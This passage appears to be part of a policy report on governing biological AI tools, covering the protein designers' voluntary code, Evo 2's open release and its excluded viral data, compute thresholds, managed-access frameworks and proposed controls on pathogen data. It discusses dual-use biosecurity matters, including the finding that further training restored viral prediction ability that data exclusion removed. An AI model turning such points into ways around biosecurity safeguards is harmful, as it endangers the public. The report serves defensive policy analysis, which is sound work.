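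Commitment 5 matters more for AI and is much vaguer. Suppose two laboratories each build a tool that designs proteins that attach to human cells. One asks a colleague whether the tool seems dangerous and posts it online the same day, while the other spends a month testing it with biosecurity specialists. Both could claim to have kept the promise, because the code does not define a "meaningful" risk and lets signatories carry out each commitment in whatever way is "appropriate for them".

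Commitment 8 does not name the "appropriate systems" and "appropriate authorities" that scientists are supposed to use. A doctoral student who thinks a colleague's virus model is too risky to release may find that no law forbids the release and no office handles the complaint.

### Signs of changed conduct

The clearest results are meetings, teaching and policy advice. Samuel Curtis, a member of the task force, spent a fellowship discussing the code with laboratories. About 40 people attended a January 2025 workshop in Washington in person to discuss putting the commitments into practice, according to his account for Rosetta Commons (2025). He and Gray also wrote a biosecurity module for protein design courses at Johns Hopkins. Members of the community advised the US government on the safety of biological AI models, drawing on a survey and discussions at two conferences, according to Rosetta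 Commons (2025). These activities fit commitments 7, 9 and 10, though it is unclear whether the meetings have become regular.

The workshop also produced the closest thing to a review of the code, *Responsible Biodesign Workshop* (Rivera, Hanke and colleagues, 2025), which builds on the commitments by recommending actions for scientists, policymakers and funders. But no revised version of the code seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. *RC Newsletter June 2026* (Rosetta Commons, 2026) still describes the balance between open research and biosecurity as a "critical debate".

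There is less evidence about what scientists do when they release a model. The protein-model paper *Diffusion Sequence Models for Enhanced Protein Representation and Generation* (2025) and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) both cite the code, but citations show only that authors know of it.

Other papers treat the risks briefly. A common checklist for machine-learning papers includes a question about safeguards for releasing any model or data with a high risk of misuse. *Oracle-Budgeted Protein Design with Stochastic Search and Iterative Imitation* (2026) answers "N/A" and states in one sentence that it releases nothing of that kind. *Leveraging generative hallucination and biophysics-informed modeling for unified biomolecular sequence-structure co-design* (2026) gives the same answer, explaining that no new trained model is being released and promising that any code will come with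 a notice that designs need expert review and biosafety screening before anyone makes them. The ethics statement in *Scaling Atomistic Protein Binder Design with Generative Pretraining and Test-Time Compute* (2026) accepts that such models could be misused and calls for "prudent oversight", but describes no specific risk or safeguard. These papers show that an author has to write very little about misuse, though three papers cannot represent a whole field, and "N/A" may be a fair answer for a modest new method.

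The code had little influence on the best-documented evaluation before a release, that of AlphaFold 3. *Biosecurity Statements Repository* (Shiying. H and ptnhean, 2025) collects between 10 and 20 examples of how developers of biological tools handle biosecurity. Its main example is AlphaFold 3, whose developers evaluated its potential for misuse and consulted more than 50 experts. But Google DeepMind had already held consultations for AlphaFold 2, years before the code existed. According to the review *Responsible AI in biotechnology* (2025), as of February 2025 nobody had publicly reported directly testing a biological design tool for misuse.

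Some developers have reduced risk by leaving viral data out of training. The protein model ESM3 came from EvolutionaryScale, a company with a signatory on its staff. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) report in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* that excluding viral proteins from ESM3's training data made the model noticeably worse at tasks involving viruses. Patrick Hsu of the Arc Institute also signed the code. The institute led the development of Evo 2, whose developers left some viruses out of its training data. Both decisions are consistent with commitment 5, but the developers might have made them without the code.

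The code's effect on DNA purchases is just as hard to isolate. No signatory's laboratory appears to have published a purchasing policy that refers to the code. Seven weeks after the launch, the White House made the same demand of federally funded scientists, so an American laboratory that changed supplier that year may have done so to protect its grants. Since the largest suppliers already screened their orders, many signatories could keep commitment 3 without changing anything.

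The code has produced discussion and advice, but there is no public evidence that it has stopped or delayed a model's release or led a laboratory to change its DNA supplier. Some effects would be invisible, such as a scientist quietly dropping a risky project.

### Asilomar in 1975 and 2025

The launch of the code prompted comparisons with the 1975 Asilomar conference in California, where molecular biologists discussed how to work safely with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Both efforts began with scientists writing rules for their own field, but they then developed very differently.

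The 1975 conference ended with a formal statement that matched precautions to the estimated risk of each kind of experiment. According to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*, the statement became the basis for NIH's guidelines on recombinant DNA and influenced the biosafety levels that laboratories still use. In 1976, NIH made compliance a condition of its funding, so even scientists who had not attended the conference or disagreed with its conclusions had to follow the rules to keep their grants.

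NIH could do this because the statement was specific enough to enforce. A university committee can check whether a laboratory has the right equipment for a certain class of experiment. The protein designers' code doesn't define classes of model or list required tests. A funder that wanted to enforce commitment 5 would first have to decide which models need an evaluation and what counts as passing. Commitment 3 was specific enough to become a funding condition, but the White House arrived at that policy separately, following an executive order issued days after the 2023 summit.

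The participants in 1975 also had an easier problem in one respect, because they left biological weapons off the agenda and concentrated on accidents. They could keep a bacterium in a sealed room, but there is no comparable way to contain a model once it has been released.

About 300 people attended the anniversary meeting, the Spirit of Asilomar, in February 2025. It produced no joint statement, but over the next three months participants wrote and revised "entreaties", public appeals on particular subjects. An entreaty needed at least 30 named backers, according to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, and 27 met that standard. Thirty backers is about a tenth of the participants, so an entreaty can represent a small minority of them.

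The entreaty on AI, *3.1 Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Biotechnology*, received far more than the minimum number of endorsements. Bloomfield, Black and colleagues report in *Biological data governance in an age of AI* that more than 100 researchers endorsed it. Among other measures, it proposes setting levels of access to data according to risk. Its abstract calls for guidelines, regulations and incentives to follow them, but says that many of the possible safeguards still need to be developed or properly tested.

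People who sign the protein designers' code make a personal promise, while those who endorse the entreaty take on no duty. But the entreaty asks governments to act, and some of its supporters have since helped to write a detailed proposal for limits on data. No government has adopted that proposal so far, but if one does, the 2025 meeting will have influenced binding rules in much the same way as the 1975 meeting did.

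### Whether scientists should regulate themselves

Protein designers understand their tools better than most officials do. In October 2023 a US executive order, since withdrawn, set reporting requirements for models trained using more than 10²³ operations, mainly on biological sequences. Curtis recalls wondering whether computing power indicates risk at all, and the people who train these models are well placed to answer that question. But someone who can design a protein does not necessarily know how an attacker would use it. Scientists can also share their knowledge with a regulator, as they did when they advised the US government.

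Self-regulation can be fast. The code appeared less than five months after the summit, while the White House took 18 months to replace its DNA screening framework. That advantage shrinks if nobody updates the code. Its text dates from March 2024 and predates both Evo 2 and AI agents that can competently operate biological software.

Scientists may also accept rules more readily from respected colleagues than from a ministry. UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development* reports signatories from more than 20 countries, so the code applies across national borders, unlike most laws. It has less authority outside the profession, because an outbreak would harm many people who had no part in writing the code.

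The most common objection to the code is that signatories face no penalty for ignoring it. Anita Cicero and Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security support the code, but they and their co-authors argue in *AI and biosecurity* (2024) that voluntary commitments "cannot stand alone". They want governments to work with experts on tests that biological models must undergo before release. According to TIME, they also point out that society does not rely on promises alone when laboratories handle live Ebola virus.

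The Ebola comparison is only partly convincing, because a protein design is harmless until someone makes the protein. The code gives this as its reason for treating DNA synthesis as the main checkpoint. Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher and listed supporter of the code, went further in a post that DailyAI reproduces, arguing that governments should control the synthesis machines and leave AI research alone. That argument, like the physical trigger in the US policy of July 2026, suits ordinary protein models better than a model that could help design a more transmissible virus.

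The code also does not bind people who have not signed it. An attacker needs only one suitable tool, which could come from any developer outside the group. However, signatories lead many of the laboratories that build the most advanced tools. If they withheld a dangerous capability, others might take years to reproduce it, which would give governments and vaccine developers time to prepare.

The objection about conflicts of interest is harder to answer. The scientists who decide whether a tool is too risky to release also gain citations, grants and sometimes companies from the tools they release. A critical participant in the 2025 Asilomar meeting made a related complaint, telling GMWatch, a group that campaigns against genetically modified food, that most people there effectively worked in biotechnology. Defenders can reply that designers have their own reasons to be careful, since one serious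 incident could bring severe restrictions on the whole field.

Some signatories have also asked for binding rules. The Institute for Protein Design's *David Baker and George Church call for enhanced controls on DNA synthesis* (2024) reports that the two scientists want companies to screen and log all synthetic DNA. Their proposal would affect their own laboratories' orders, but DNA suppliers would do most of the work. Signatories have been less willing to propose binding limits on the release of their own software.

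Journals and conferences could fix some of this without waiting for a law. They could require authors to name their DNA supplier, which would make commitment 3 easy to check. For new models, they could replace the general question about safeguards with specific ones, such as whether the training data included viruses that infect people, who assessed the risks, and what the assessors tested. An editor could then send back a paper if the answer given was "N/A".

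## Evo 2 and the release of open-weight biological models

The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, released Evo 2 in February 2025 and explained which viruses it had left out of the training data. It also published the weights, so anyone can now run the model without Arc's knowledge. No US law required Arc to seek permission before releasing the model.

### What Arc released and what it left out

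Evo 2 learned to predict the next nucleotide in a DNA sequence, much as a language model learns to predict the next word in a text. Evolution tends to remove harmful changes, so a mutation that the model rates as improbable may well be damaging. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025) reports that Evo 2 was more than 90 per cent accurate at separating harmless variants of BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, from potentially harmful ones.

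The model can also write new DNA by predicting one nucleotide after another. It can produce sequences as long as the genome of a simple bacterium, though they may not work. Arc's researchers suggest more modest uses, such as designing a genetic switch that turns on a gene therapy only in liver cells.

Arc built Evo 2 with the chip maker NVIDIA and scientists from three Californian universities. They trained it on 9.3 trillion nucleotides from bacteria, plants, people and many other organisms, including more than 128,000 whole genomes. They released the weights, the training data and the code for training and running the model, along with Evo Designer, a website that is easier to use. The release was unusually complete, since many open-weight chatbots come without their training data.

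The main omission from Evo 2's training data is pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms, which Arc excluded because of the ethical and safety risks. ScienceBlog describes the excluded material more exactly as the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals, plants and fungi. Arc kept the genomes of bacteriophages because these viruses infect only bacteria.

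Arc's researchers also tested whether the omission had worked, and found that the model did no better than chance on some tasks involving the excluded viruses. When they tried to make it produce proteins from disease-causing viruses, they got sequences they called "effectively random", according to ScienceBlog. *AI‑Designed Viruses Are a Test of Whether Biosecurity Can Keep Pace*, in Homeland Security News Wire, also says that the model performed poorly on proteins from viruses that infect humans.

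These results are good evidence about the model as Arc released it, but the developers were testing their own work, and other people can modify an open model after its release. Later assessments treat excluding data as a useful but incomplete protection that further training may weaken, though nobody has yet established by how much.

The exclusion also means that a laboratory studying influenza or a wheat virus will get little help from Evo 2, even if it only wants to develop a vaccine or a healthier crop.

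### The bacteriophage experiment

Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used Evo 2 and its predecessor, Evo 1, to generate the bacteriophages described earlier. They posted the results in September 2025, as Science News' *AI generated its first working genome* reported, and the journal *Science* published them on 6 August 2026. Stanford University (2026) presents the work as a way to develop new antibiotics. Doctors in some countries already treat stubborn infections with phages, but bacteria can become resistant to a single phage, as they can to a drug.

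The team used the well-studied phage ΦX174 as a template and trained the models further on the genomes of related phages. According to Financial Express' *Scientists design AI viruses unknown in nature*, the models generated thousands of candidates, and the researchers chose 285 to make and test in *E. coli*. Sixteen worked. A mixture of the new phages killed bacteria that had become resistant to ΦX174.

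The working genomes carried between 67 and 392 new mutations compared with the nearest natural strain. ΦX174 has only about 5,400 nucleotides, so the largest difference is roughly 7 per cent of the genome, which is a lot for one round of design. One of the phages might count as a new species under some definitions. But the researchers relied on a close natural relative, a very small genome and a laboratory test that could sort a few hundred candidates safely. Many viruses that infect people have much larger genomes, and testing hundreds of candidates for such a virus would be far more dangerous.

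Tom Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins commented on the study in *Science*. Common Dreams quotes them as writing that AI can now compose viral genomes but that "the governance to safely steer it does not" exist. They called the exclusion of human viruses commendable but warned that other developers may be less careful. Kovac reports in *AI just created a virus not found in nature* that they want new oversight measures, which might include policies from NIH and the World Health Organization.

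Their criticism is more justified for the computational work than for the laboratory work. Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity scholar at King's College London, points out that rules already cover laboratory safety, genetic modification and dangerous pathogens. She says it is difficult to connect these rules to the new ability to design biology on a computer. Pappas quotes her in *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses* and notes that the safety measures in the phage study were largely voluntary. The study sensibly urges anyone doing such work to consult safety and security professionals, but this advice is not binding.

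Experts also disagree more about what the rules should measure than about whether rules are needed. Allison Berke of RAND told Pappas that nobody knows how a model's training data translates into ability. A model might need data on a particular virus to reproduce it, or it might extrapolate from a general collection of viral genomes, which would be much harder to guard against. Berke also said that early signs of an ability to design viruses would not show how soon a full ability might follow.

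### Evo 2 and the compute thresholds

Lawmakers have mostly avoided these uncertainties by counting training compute. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, the unit of data a model reads. For Evo 2, a token is one nucleotide. Two of the six operations go into making a prediction and about four into working out how to adjust the parameters.

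*Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet* gives the two inputs as 40 billion parameters and 9.3 trillion nucleotides. The estimate is therefore:

6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (9.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The model's software page, *Evo 2*, describes a dataset of 8.8 trillion tokens. Using that figure would lower the result only to 2.1 × 10²⁴. The rule of thumb was also devised for a different model architecture, so even the first digit is unreliable.

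The order of magnitude is consistent with the hardware. Arc used more than 2,000 NVIDIA H100 chips for several months. If each chip averaged about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a plausible rate for training, 2,000 of them would perform about 5 × 10²⁴ operations in three months. Some of that time may have gone into trial runs and smaller versions.

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Position of Evo 2 | Effect of crossing the threshold |
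|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, for biological models (revoked) | 10²³ | About 22 times above | Developer reports to the federal government |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | About 4.5 times below | Presumption of systemic risk, for general-purpose models only |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | About 45 times below | Duties for developers of broad foundation models, with the main ones falling on large companies |

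Only Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023, had a threshold written for biology. It set the threshold at 10²⁶ training operations for AI models in general and 10²³ for those trained mainly on biological sequences, because biological models are much smaller than chatbots. Developers of models above these thresholds had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the weights and how the models performed in safety tests. The order did not stop them from publishing the weights.

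President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, a month before Arc released Evo 2, and no federal threshold for biological models has replaced the order's. With the same training data, Arc would have needed a model of about 180 billion parameters, more than four times the size of Evo 2, to reach the EU's threshold, and one of about 1.8 trillion to reach California's. Even a model above the EU's threshold might have been covered by the EU law's exclusion for scientific research.

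A lower threshold would cover more biological models, but it would not distinguish the risky ones. Training a model of only 1.8 billion parameters on Evo 2's dataset would reach 10²³ operations. A group that trained such a model on crop genomes would have had to report it under Biden's order, while a small model trained on sensitive measurements of dangerous viruses could have fallen below the threshold.

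Training compute also doesn't show what a developer left out of the training data. Evo 2 would have needed about as much compute if Arc had included the viruses it excluded, but excluding them may have affected the model's risk more than a large change in size would have. Size doesn't determine what a model can do either. Evo 2's developers say that a later version with 20 billion parameters performs as well as the larger original at twice the speed. A compute threshold could still help officials find models worth examining if developers also had to fill out a form about their training data.

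### How many tools are open and how many have safeguards

Evo 2 is open and has some safeguards, which are much rarer than openness among biological tools. In September 2025, RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience published the Global Risk Index, a survey of 57 leading biological tools, which found that 82.5 per cent had at least one open-source component. The index sorts tools into eight types, from protein engineering to the automation of experiments. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, argues that the tools pose a different kind of threat from language models and need structured monitoring.

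In early 2025, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, published the other survey mentioned earlier. The survey found safeguards in only 3 per cent of 375 tools (about 11).

Neither survey shows that nearly all biological tools are dangerously exposed. The 57 tools were a selection of the most capable, and a tool's single open component might be its code rather than its trained weights. Epoch AI looked at a wider range of models, many of which may need no safeguards. For example, a program that predicts whether two proteins will stick together is usually harmless. The share of high-risk tools that have safeguards would be more useful, but it can't be calculated from these two percentages. Both counts also predate many of the models now in use.

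### Managed access

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), written for NTI, offers a way to match restrictions to risk. It followed six case studies, a second round of interviews with 15 people and a workshop with experts.

Under their framework, the checks on a user depend on how risky the tool is and how much of it the user receives. Someone who downloads the full model faces stricter checks than someone who uses it through an application programming interface (API). An API sends requests to a copy on the host's computers, where the host can watch for unusual use.

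| Risk level | Example | Who may have the full model | Who may use the API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | A tool that predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | A broad foundation model that nobody has validated by experiment | Identified users with a legitimate affiliation | Anyone |
| 3, medium | A design tool for one virus used in gene therapy, unlikely to work on others | Identified users with a reason to need it | Identified users with a legitimate affiliation |
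| 4, high | A model trained on high-risk pathogens and validated with new experimental data | Identified users with a specific project that requires it | Identified users with a reason to need it |

The lightest checks resemble an ordinary website registration. The host confirms an email address or phone number and looks for a link to a relevant institution or group. If users must also give a reason for access, the host might hold a video call or look at government identification, and check publications or other evidence that they work in science. For the most sensitive access, the host would examine the project itself by reviewing grant documents or asking a colleague who knows the plans. Carter and Butchello note that DNA suppliers ask for more than this when a customer orders a dangerous sequence. The difference is reasonable because software does not supply biological material.

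In February 2025, Evo 2 closely matched Carter and Butchello's example of a level 2 tool. Arc could have opened Evo Designer to everyone and given the weights only to identified users. They add that a model may deserve a higher level once experiments confirm its new designs. The phage study might have raised Evo 2's level by that standard, but it appeared seven months after the weights became public.

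A model that took more compute to train does not necessarily belong in a higher risk level. Evo 2 is one of the largest biological models but fits the second-lowest level, while a much smaller model can belong in the highest if it was trained on new measurements of dangerous pathogens.

Assigning the level is the hardest part. A good assessment requires knowledge of weapons, attackers and biology, and many developers have no access to experts in these fields. They have to work from a list of misuse scenarios and three warning signs: new experimental data, designs unlike anything in nature, and the ability to work across many organisms. Two careful laboratories could place the same model at different levels. A developer who wants many users has an incentive to choose the lower level, and no outside body has to confirm the choice.

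Developers could run the checks themselves or leave them to a shared platform. Funders could host tools for the scientists they support, and one participant in the project suggested that journals host the tools they publish. A platform operator who already knows the members can check them with little extra work. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, plans managed access for its own AI system. It held a workshop in Nairobi in March 2026 where experts discussed how to make access fair. CEPI wants clear criteria, set in advance, so that responsible scientists anywhere can get the data and tools they need.

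A government platform might have the money and staff, but foreign users might not trust it. An interviewee also told Carter and Butchello that some scientists may not want to identify themselves because they fear their research interests could make them targets for intimidation or funding cuts.

Small laboratories would feel the cost most. They would need computers to host the model, lawyers to draft licences and staff to check applicants for years after a grant ends. A university group whose members leave every few years could struggle to maintain even simple registration. National laboratories, by contrast, told the two researchers that they already had the computers, contracts staff and vetting procedures.

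Academic incentives also discourage scientists from restricting their models. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), by an academic at the University of Virginia, explains that promotion committees took years to recognise open-source software and that most would give little credit for a managed release. A young scientist who restricted a model could therefore do more work for less recognition. Carter and Butchello want funders to provide free or cheap computing to developers who manage access properly. That would help with costs, but universities and journals would also have to stop treating restricted releases as inferior.

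### "Know your scientist"

In *Know your scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) propose moving much of the checking from developers to research institutions. The idea comes from banking, where "know your customer" rules require a bank to identify its customers and watch for suspicious transactions. The three tiers of their system are layers of protection that work together, whereas the tiers in NTI's framework are levels of risk.

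First, a scientist applies through an employer, such as a university, hospital or company. The employer confirms the scientist's identity, role and purpose, and checks government lists of prohibited people and organisations. The host of the AI tool decides which employers to trust, and would demand more evidence of good oversight for a model that designs whole genomes than for a small protein model.

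In the second tier, the host screens the model's output. Suppose one scientist has declared a vaccine project and another a study of mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. If both generate sequences that resemble influenza proteins, the host would flag both results. A reviewer would probably let the vaccine scientist continue but ask the other for an explanation. In the third tier, the host looks for mismatches between users' declared projects and their results over a longer period, and a person would have to review the evidence before the host suspended anyone.

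If an institution vouched carelessly, hosts could stop trusting it, and all its scientists could lose access. Feldman and colleagues think hosts could adopt the system immediately without a new law, but without a law any host is free to ignore it.

A start-up or independent researcher would need a sponsor to take responsibility for them, which could be an established institution or a vetting company that charges a fee. Feldman and colleagues treat an institution's refusal to sponsor someone as a possible sign of risk, but the institution's lawyers may just as easily have seen no benefit in accepting liability for a stranger. A host that counted such refusals against applicants would penalise people for having few connections.

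Feldman and colleagues state another limit of the system. It works only when the developer or a trusted third party runs the tool, because anyone with a copy of an open model can use it without the checks. The system could have governed Evo Designer, but it cannot govern the copies of Evo 2 that people have already downloaded.

### The arguments about weights

The strongest argument for caution is that releasing a model's weights cannot be undone. If an open model turns out to have a problem, its developer can publish a better version but cannot make anyone delete the old one. The developer may also learn of the problem late, since it has no record of how people use the model.

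When a model is expensive to train, withholding its weights can limit access even if its code and data are public. Arc published the code and data for Evo 2, so another group could in principle train an equivalent model, but it would need a very large computing cluster. Arc also published the weights, which removed that expense for everyone. Withholding the weights of a small model while publishing its data would limit access much less.

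Open weights allow kinds of scrutiny that an ordinary API does not. *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026) uses Evo 2's internal signals to look for biosecurity concerns in metagenomic data, which is DNA from the mixture of organisms in a sample. Such work normally requires access to a model's internals. Citing biosecurity, the researchers did not publish their code and data, but offer them on request to people who pass a review. Open release of a model can evidently coexist with managed access to a defensive tool built on it.

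Privacy is another reason to release weights. A hospital may not be allowed to send its patients' genomes to an outside company, and a drug developer will not want to show an unpatented design to a host run by a competitor. Both can run a downloaded model on their own computers. This privacy conflicts with biosecurity monitoring, because a host has to see what users are doing to notice anything suspicious. A platform could reduce the conflict with strict confidentiality rules, but users would have to trust it to follow them.

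The argument about poorer institutions is more evenly balanced. Open weights are free, and they keep working if the developer runs out of money or stops serving a country. Laboratories can adapt them to local crops or diseases without asking a foreign company. But running the largest models takes powerful computers and some expertise. Carter and Butchello argue that a free, well-designed API can reach more people than a download, and some APIs let users adapt a model with their own data. Which is fairer depends on who pays for the API and who can use it.

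For most biological tools, the benefits of openness easily justify the small risk. The case for managed access is strongest for models that predict or design dangerous properties of pathogens. Developers can also release these models in stages, first offering an API and inviting outside specialists to test the model, then publishing the weights if the testers find little cause for concern. Researchers who need the weights immediately could apply for them. Arc launched the Evo Designer website alongside the weights, so it could have offered only the website for the first few months. Evo 2 performed badly on human viruses, so outside testers might well have agreed to the release of its weights.

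## Limits on pathogen data and publication, and the case for openness

Arc left viruses that infect people out of Evo 2's training data, but their genomes are still available online. Other researchers later trained the model further on the kind of genomes Arc had excluded. This made it better at predicting viral sequences it had not seen, and at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus escape immunity. The experiment shows that leaving data out gives limited protection if someone else can put it back, though it does not show that the model could design a working virus.

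Bloomfield and colleagues, who include some of the scientists behind that experiment, propose controlling the most sensitive pathogen data before anyone posts it, while keeping most biological data open. They published the proposal in *Science* in February 2026 and set out the technical details in a longer paper.

### The five Biosecurity Data Levels

The proposal sorts data by what an AI model could learn from it.

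| Level | What the data could teach a model | Access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything not listed below, which is the vast majority of biological data | Open to anyone |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes | Managed access, with records of use and limits on bulk downloads |
| BDL-2 | Traits such as host range and survival in the environment, for virus families that could cause pandemics in animals | Users with a verified identity, who log in with a hardware key |
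| BDL-3 | Traits such as transmissibility and resistance to treatment, for virus families likely to infect people | Approval for a particular use, inside a secure computing environment |
| BDL-4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses worse than natural strains | Screening of users in advance, and stricter checks inside the secure environment |

The names recall the biosafety levels of laboratories, but the two scales are unrelated. Data from a high-containment laboratory can belong at BDL-0.

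BDL-1 consists mostly of genetic sequences and protein structures. The higher levels add functional data, which are measurements of what a virus does, such as how a mutation changes its ability to enter human cells. Bloomfield and colleagues expect functional data to matter most, because cells and organisms are so complex that a genome alone reveals little about how a virus will behave.

In the secure environments for BDL-3 and BDL-4, a scientist sends code to the computer that holds the data instead of downloading the data, and only results that pass a check can leave. The operator would not let anyone export the weights of a model trained on the most hazardous data, so a laboratory could not release such a model openly. However, Bloomfield and colleagues argue that the controls could make it safer to release other models. If functional data on human viruses is hard to get, a developer has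 less reason to fear that others will use it to retrain an open-weight model.

Suppose a university laboratory plans to measure how thousands of mutations in an influenza protein affect how antibodies bind to it. Before collecting data, the lead scientist would assign a level, ideally with a simple tool. A committee trained in the rules would review that decision by a guaranteed deadline. The laboratory could appeal to an independent body if it disagreed.

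A new Pathogen Data Board would write the rules and would itself review the most worrying kinds of experiment. Its members would be experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to make the board independent because NIH, which has run many earlier oversight systems, also pays for much of the research. The rules would cover privately funded scientists too, unlike the July 2026 policy. If Congress does not act quickly, Bloomfield and colleagues would accept a first version from NIH that covers only its grantees.

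They also want rules that leave little to local judgement. They criticise older policies for asking scientists whether a dangerous result is "reasonably anticipated", but they use the same phrase in their own levels to describe what a model might learn. They accept that the board would have to replace the phrase with specific virus families, types of measurement and quantities of data. Until that is done, two committees could put the influenza project at different levels.

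### Why the proposal covers only new data

The proposal does not restrict existing data. People have already copied the public databases, so requiring a password for the originals would stop few determined users and inconvenience everyone else.

The data already in public repositories limit what BDL-1 could achieve. They include so many sequences of the COVID-19 virus that another thousand would improve a model very little. Restricting new sequences would make more difference for a little-studied virus family, but those are also the viruses that health agencies most need to hear about.

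The case for BDL-3 and BDL-4 is stronger. Functional data is scarce and takes money and skilled staff to produce, so much of the data most useful for a future model may not exist yet.

But these levels assume that larger models won't be able to infer dangerous traits from the sequences already in public databases, and that may be wrong. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models already predict viral fitness (roughly, how well a virus reproduces) from sequences alone. If larger models can infer dangerous traits the same way, controls on functional data will matter much less. The experiments with Evo 2 and ESM3 showed that removing viral data weakens a model, but they did not measure how much each type of data contributes. Bloomfield and colleagues call for tests to measure this, and describe their levels as hypotheses.

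### Controlled access to human genetic data

Scientists already accept similar limits on human genetic data to protect privacy. NIH generally requires its grantees to protect individuals' genetic data, and committees of NIH staff decide who may use it. In England, OpenSAFELY lets researchers analyse health records without taking copies. In the United States, the National COVID Cohort Collaborative does the same for the records of COVID-19 patients. Bloomfield and colleagues say in the *Science* article that these systems, "although imperfect", show that governance and scientific progress can coexist (quoted in Newsmax's *Scientists*, 2026).

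NIH's committees can take months to answer a request, some scientists find their decisions arbitrary, and appealing is difficult or impossible, so the proposal includes deadlines and an appeals body. The secure environments for health records handle mostly statistical work, and training a large AI model inside one would need far more computing power. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for a shared platform so that small laboratories can comply.

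Pathogen data is also harder to make safe than patient data. A hospital can remove names and addresses from its records and keep most of their scientific value. In a dataset on how a virus becomes more transmissible, the sensitive part is the finding itself, so the operator has to rely on controlling who uses the data.

The United States also restricts human genetic data for national security reasons. Since April 2025, a Justice Department rule has barred Americans from most commercial deals that would give China, Russia and four other countries access to the genomes of more than 100 Americans. The rule exempts federally funded research and expressly excludes pathogen data found in human samples. It is meant to keep foreign governments from exploiting information about Americans, so it depends on who receives the data. It would not stop an American from downloading a dangerous viral dataset,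 whereas the Biosecurity Data Levels could in principle give a vaccine laboratory in any country access to one.

### Adoption so far

As of mid-November 2026, no government or research funder appears to have adopted the Biosecurity Data Levels or an equivalent. In August, *Deterrence by Resilience*, a report by Sherwood Randall from Harvard's Belfer Center, still recommended that the US government set up an office for biological data and expand access controls according to the data's sensitivity. That month, British officials were considering limits on partnerships that involve genome data, but they have published no rule.

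Two bills introduced in Congress in September have similar-sounding aims. One of them, the Protecting Biological Data as Critical Infrastructure Act, would make the federal cybersecurity agency responsible for the security of genetic data systems, according to the National Law Review. That would help keep intruders out of a database but would not restrict which data the owner may make public.

EBRC (2026), a consortium of engineering biologists, describes the current rules for access to biological data as an incompatible patchwork and recommends one managed-access system with a single data-use agreement. Scientists who now fill out different forms for each repository might more readily accept controls on a few sensitive datasets if access to the rest became simpler.

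### The US presumption that research stays open

The US government has a long-standing policy against restricting ordinary scientific papers. It grew out of a Cold War argument about whether American publications were helping the Soviet Union build missiles. In 1982, a National Academies committee concluded that open scientific achievement would make the country safer than secrecy would, according to *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), the National Academies' record of the April 2025 workshop.

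President Ronald Reagan made this government policy in 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). Under the directive, the results of fundamental research, meaning basic and applied research that scientists would ordinarily publish, stay unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires control, the government should classify the work, and where possible it should decide whether to classify before the research begins. Agencies may not otherwise restrict federally funded fundamental research unless a statute allows it.

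NSDD-189 binds federal agencies but not journals, which can refuse any paper. The directive makes an exception for statutes, so Congress could adopt the Biosecurity Data Levels by law. An NIH rule that limited access to unclassified virus data could conflict with the directive, and the White House might have to clarify or amend it first.

### The H5N1 papers

The best-known test of this openness came in 2011, when two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, submitted papers on H5N1 bird flu viruses they had altered in the laboratory. The altered viruses could spread through the air between ferrets, which stand in for people in influenza research.

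The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals leave out methodological details. A World Health Organization panel favoured full publication because of its value to public health. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised manuscripts and changed its position, though a third of the members who voted still opposed publishing Fouchier's paper in full. Both papers appeared that year.

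The board had no power to stop either journal. The Dutch government had more power, and required Fouchier to obtain an export licence before he sent his revised paper to *Science*. The American recommendation was also hard to carry out because nobody had a working system for giving the missing details to the influenza researchers who needed them. A secure environment could now do this for a dataset, but it would be less suitable for a page of laboratory methods, because a reader can remember them.

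Michael Imperiale, a virologist who sat on the board at the time, told the 2025 workshop that publication is far too late to intervene. By then the scientists have done the work, presented it to colleagues and built their careers on it.

### How journals and preprint servers decide

Journal publishers began to cooperate on dual-use papers after the anthrax letters of 2001 and issued a joint statement in 2003. Valda Vinson of *Science* told the workshop that journals normally expect authors to share their data and code but consider exceptions for intellectual property, privacy and biosecurity. Journals often reject intellectual property as a reason for withholding data. They handle biosecurity case by case, and Vinson said they "don't really have a good general solution".

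How much a paper discloses can depend on the journal's editor, as two cases show. The editor at *Science* consulted several experts and federal law enforcement about a paper on gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population, then limited what the paper disclosed. An editor at *Nature* weighed the risks of a paper on making opiates in yeast and decided not to limit it. Kenneth Oye of MIT, who described both cases, thought this approach was reasonable, provided that the editors and authors are trustworthy.

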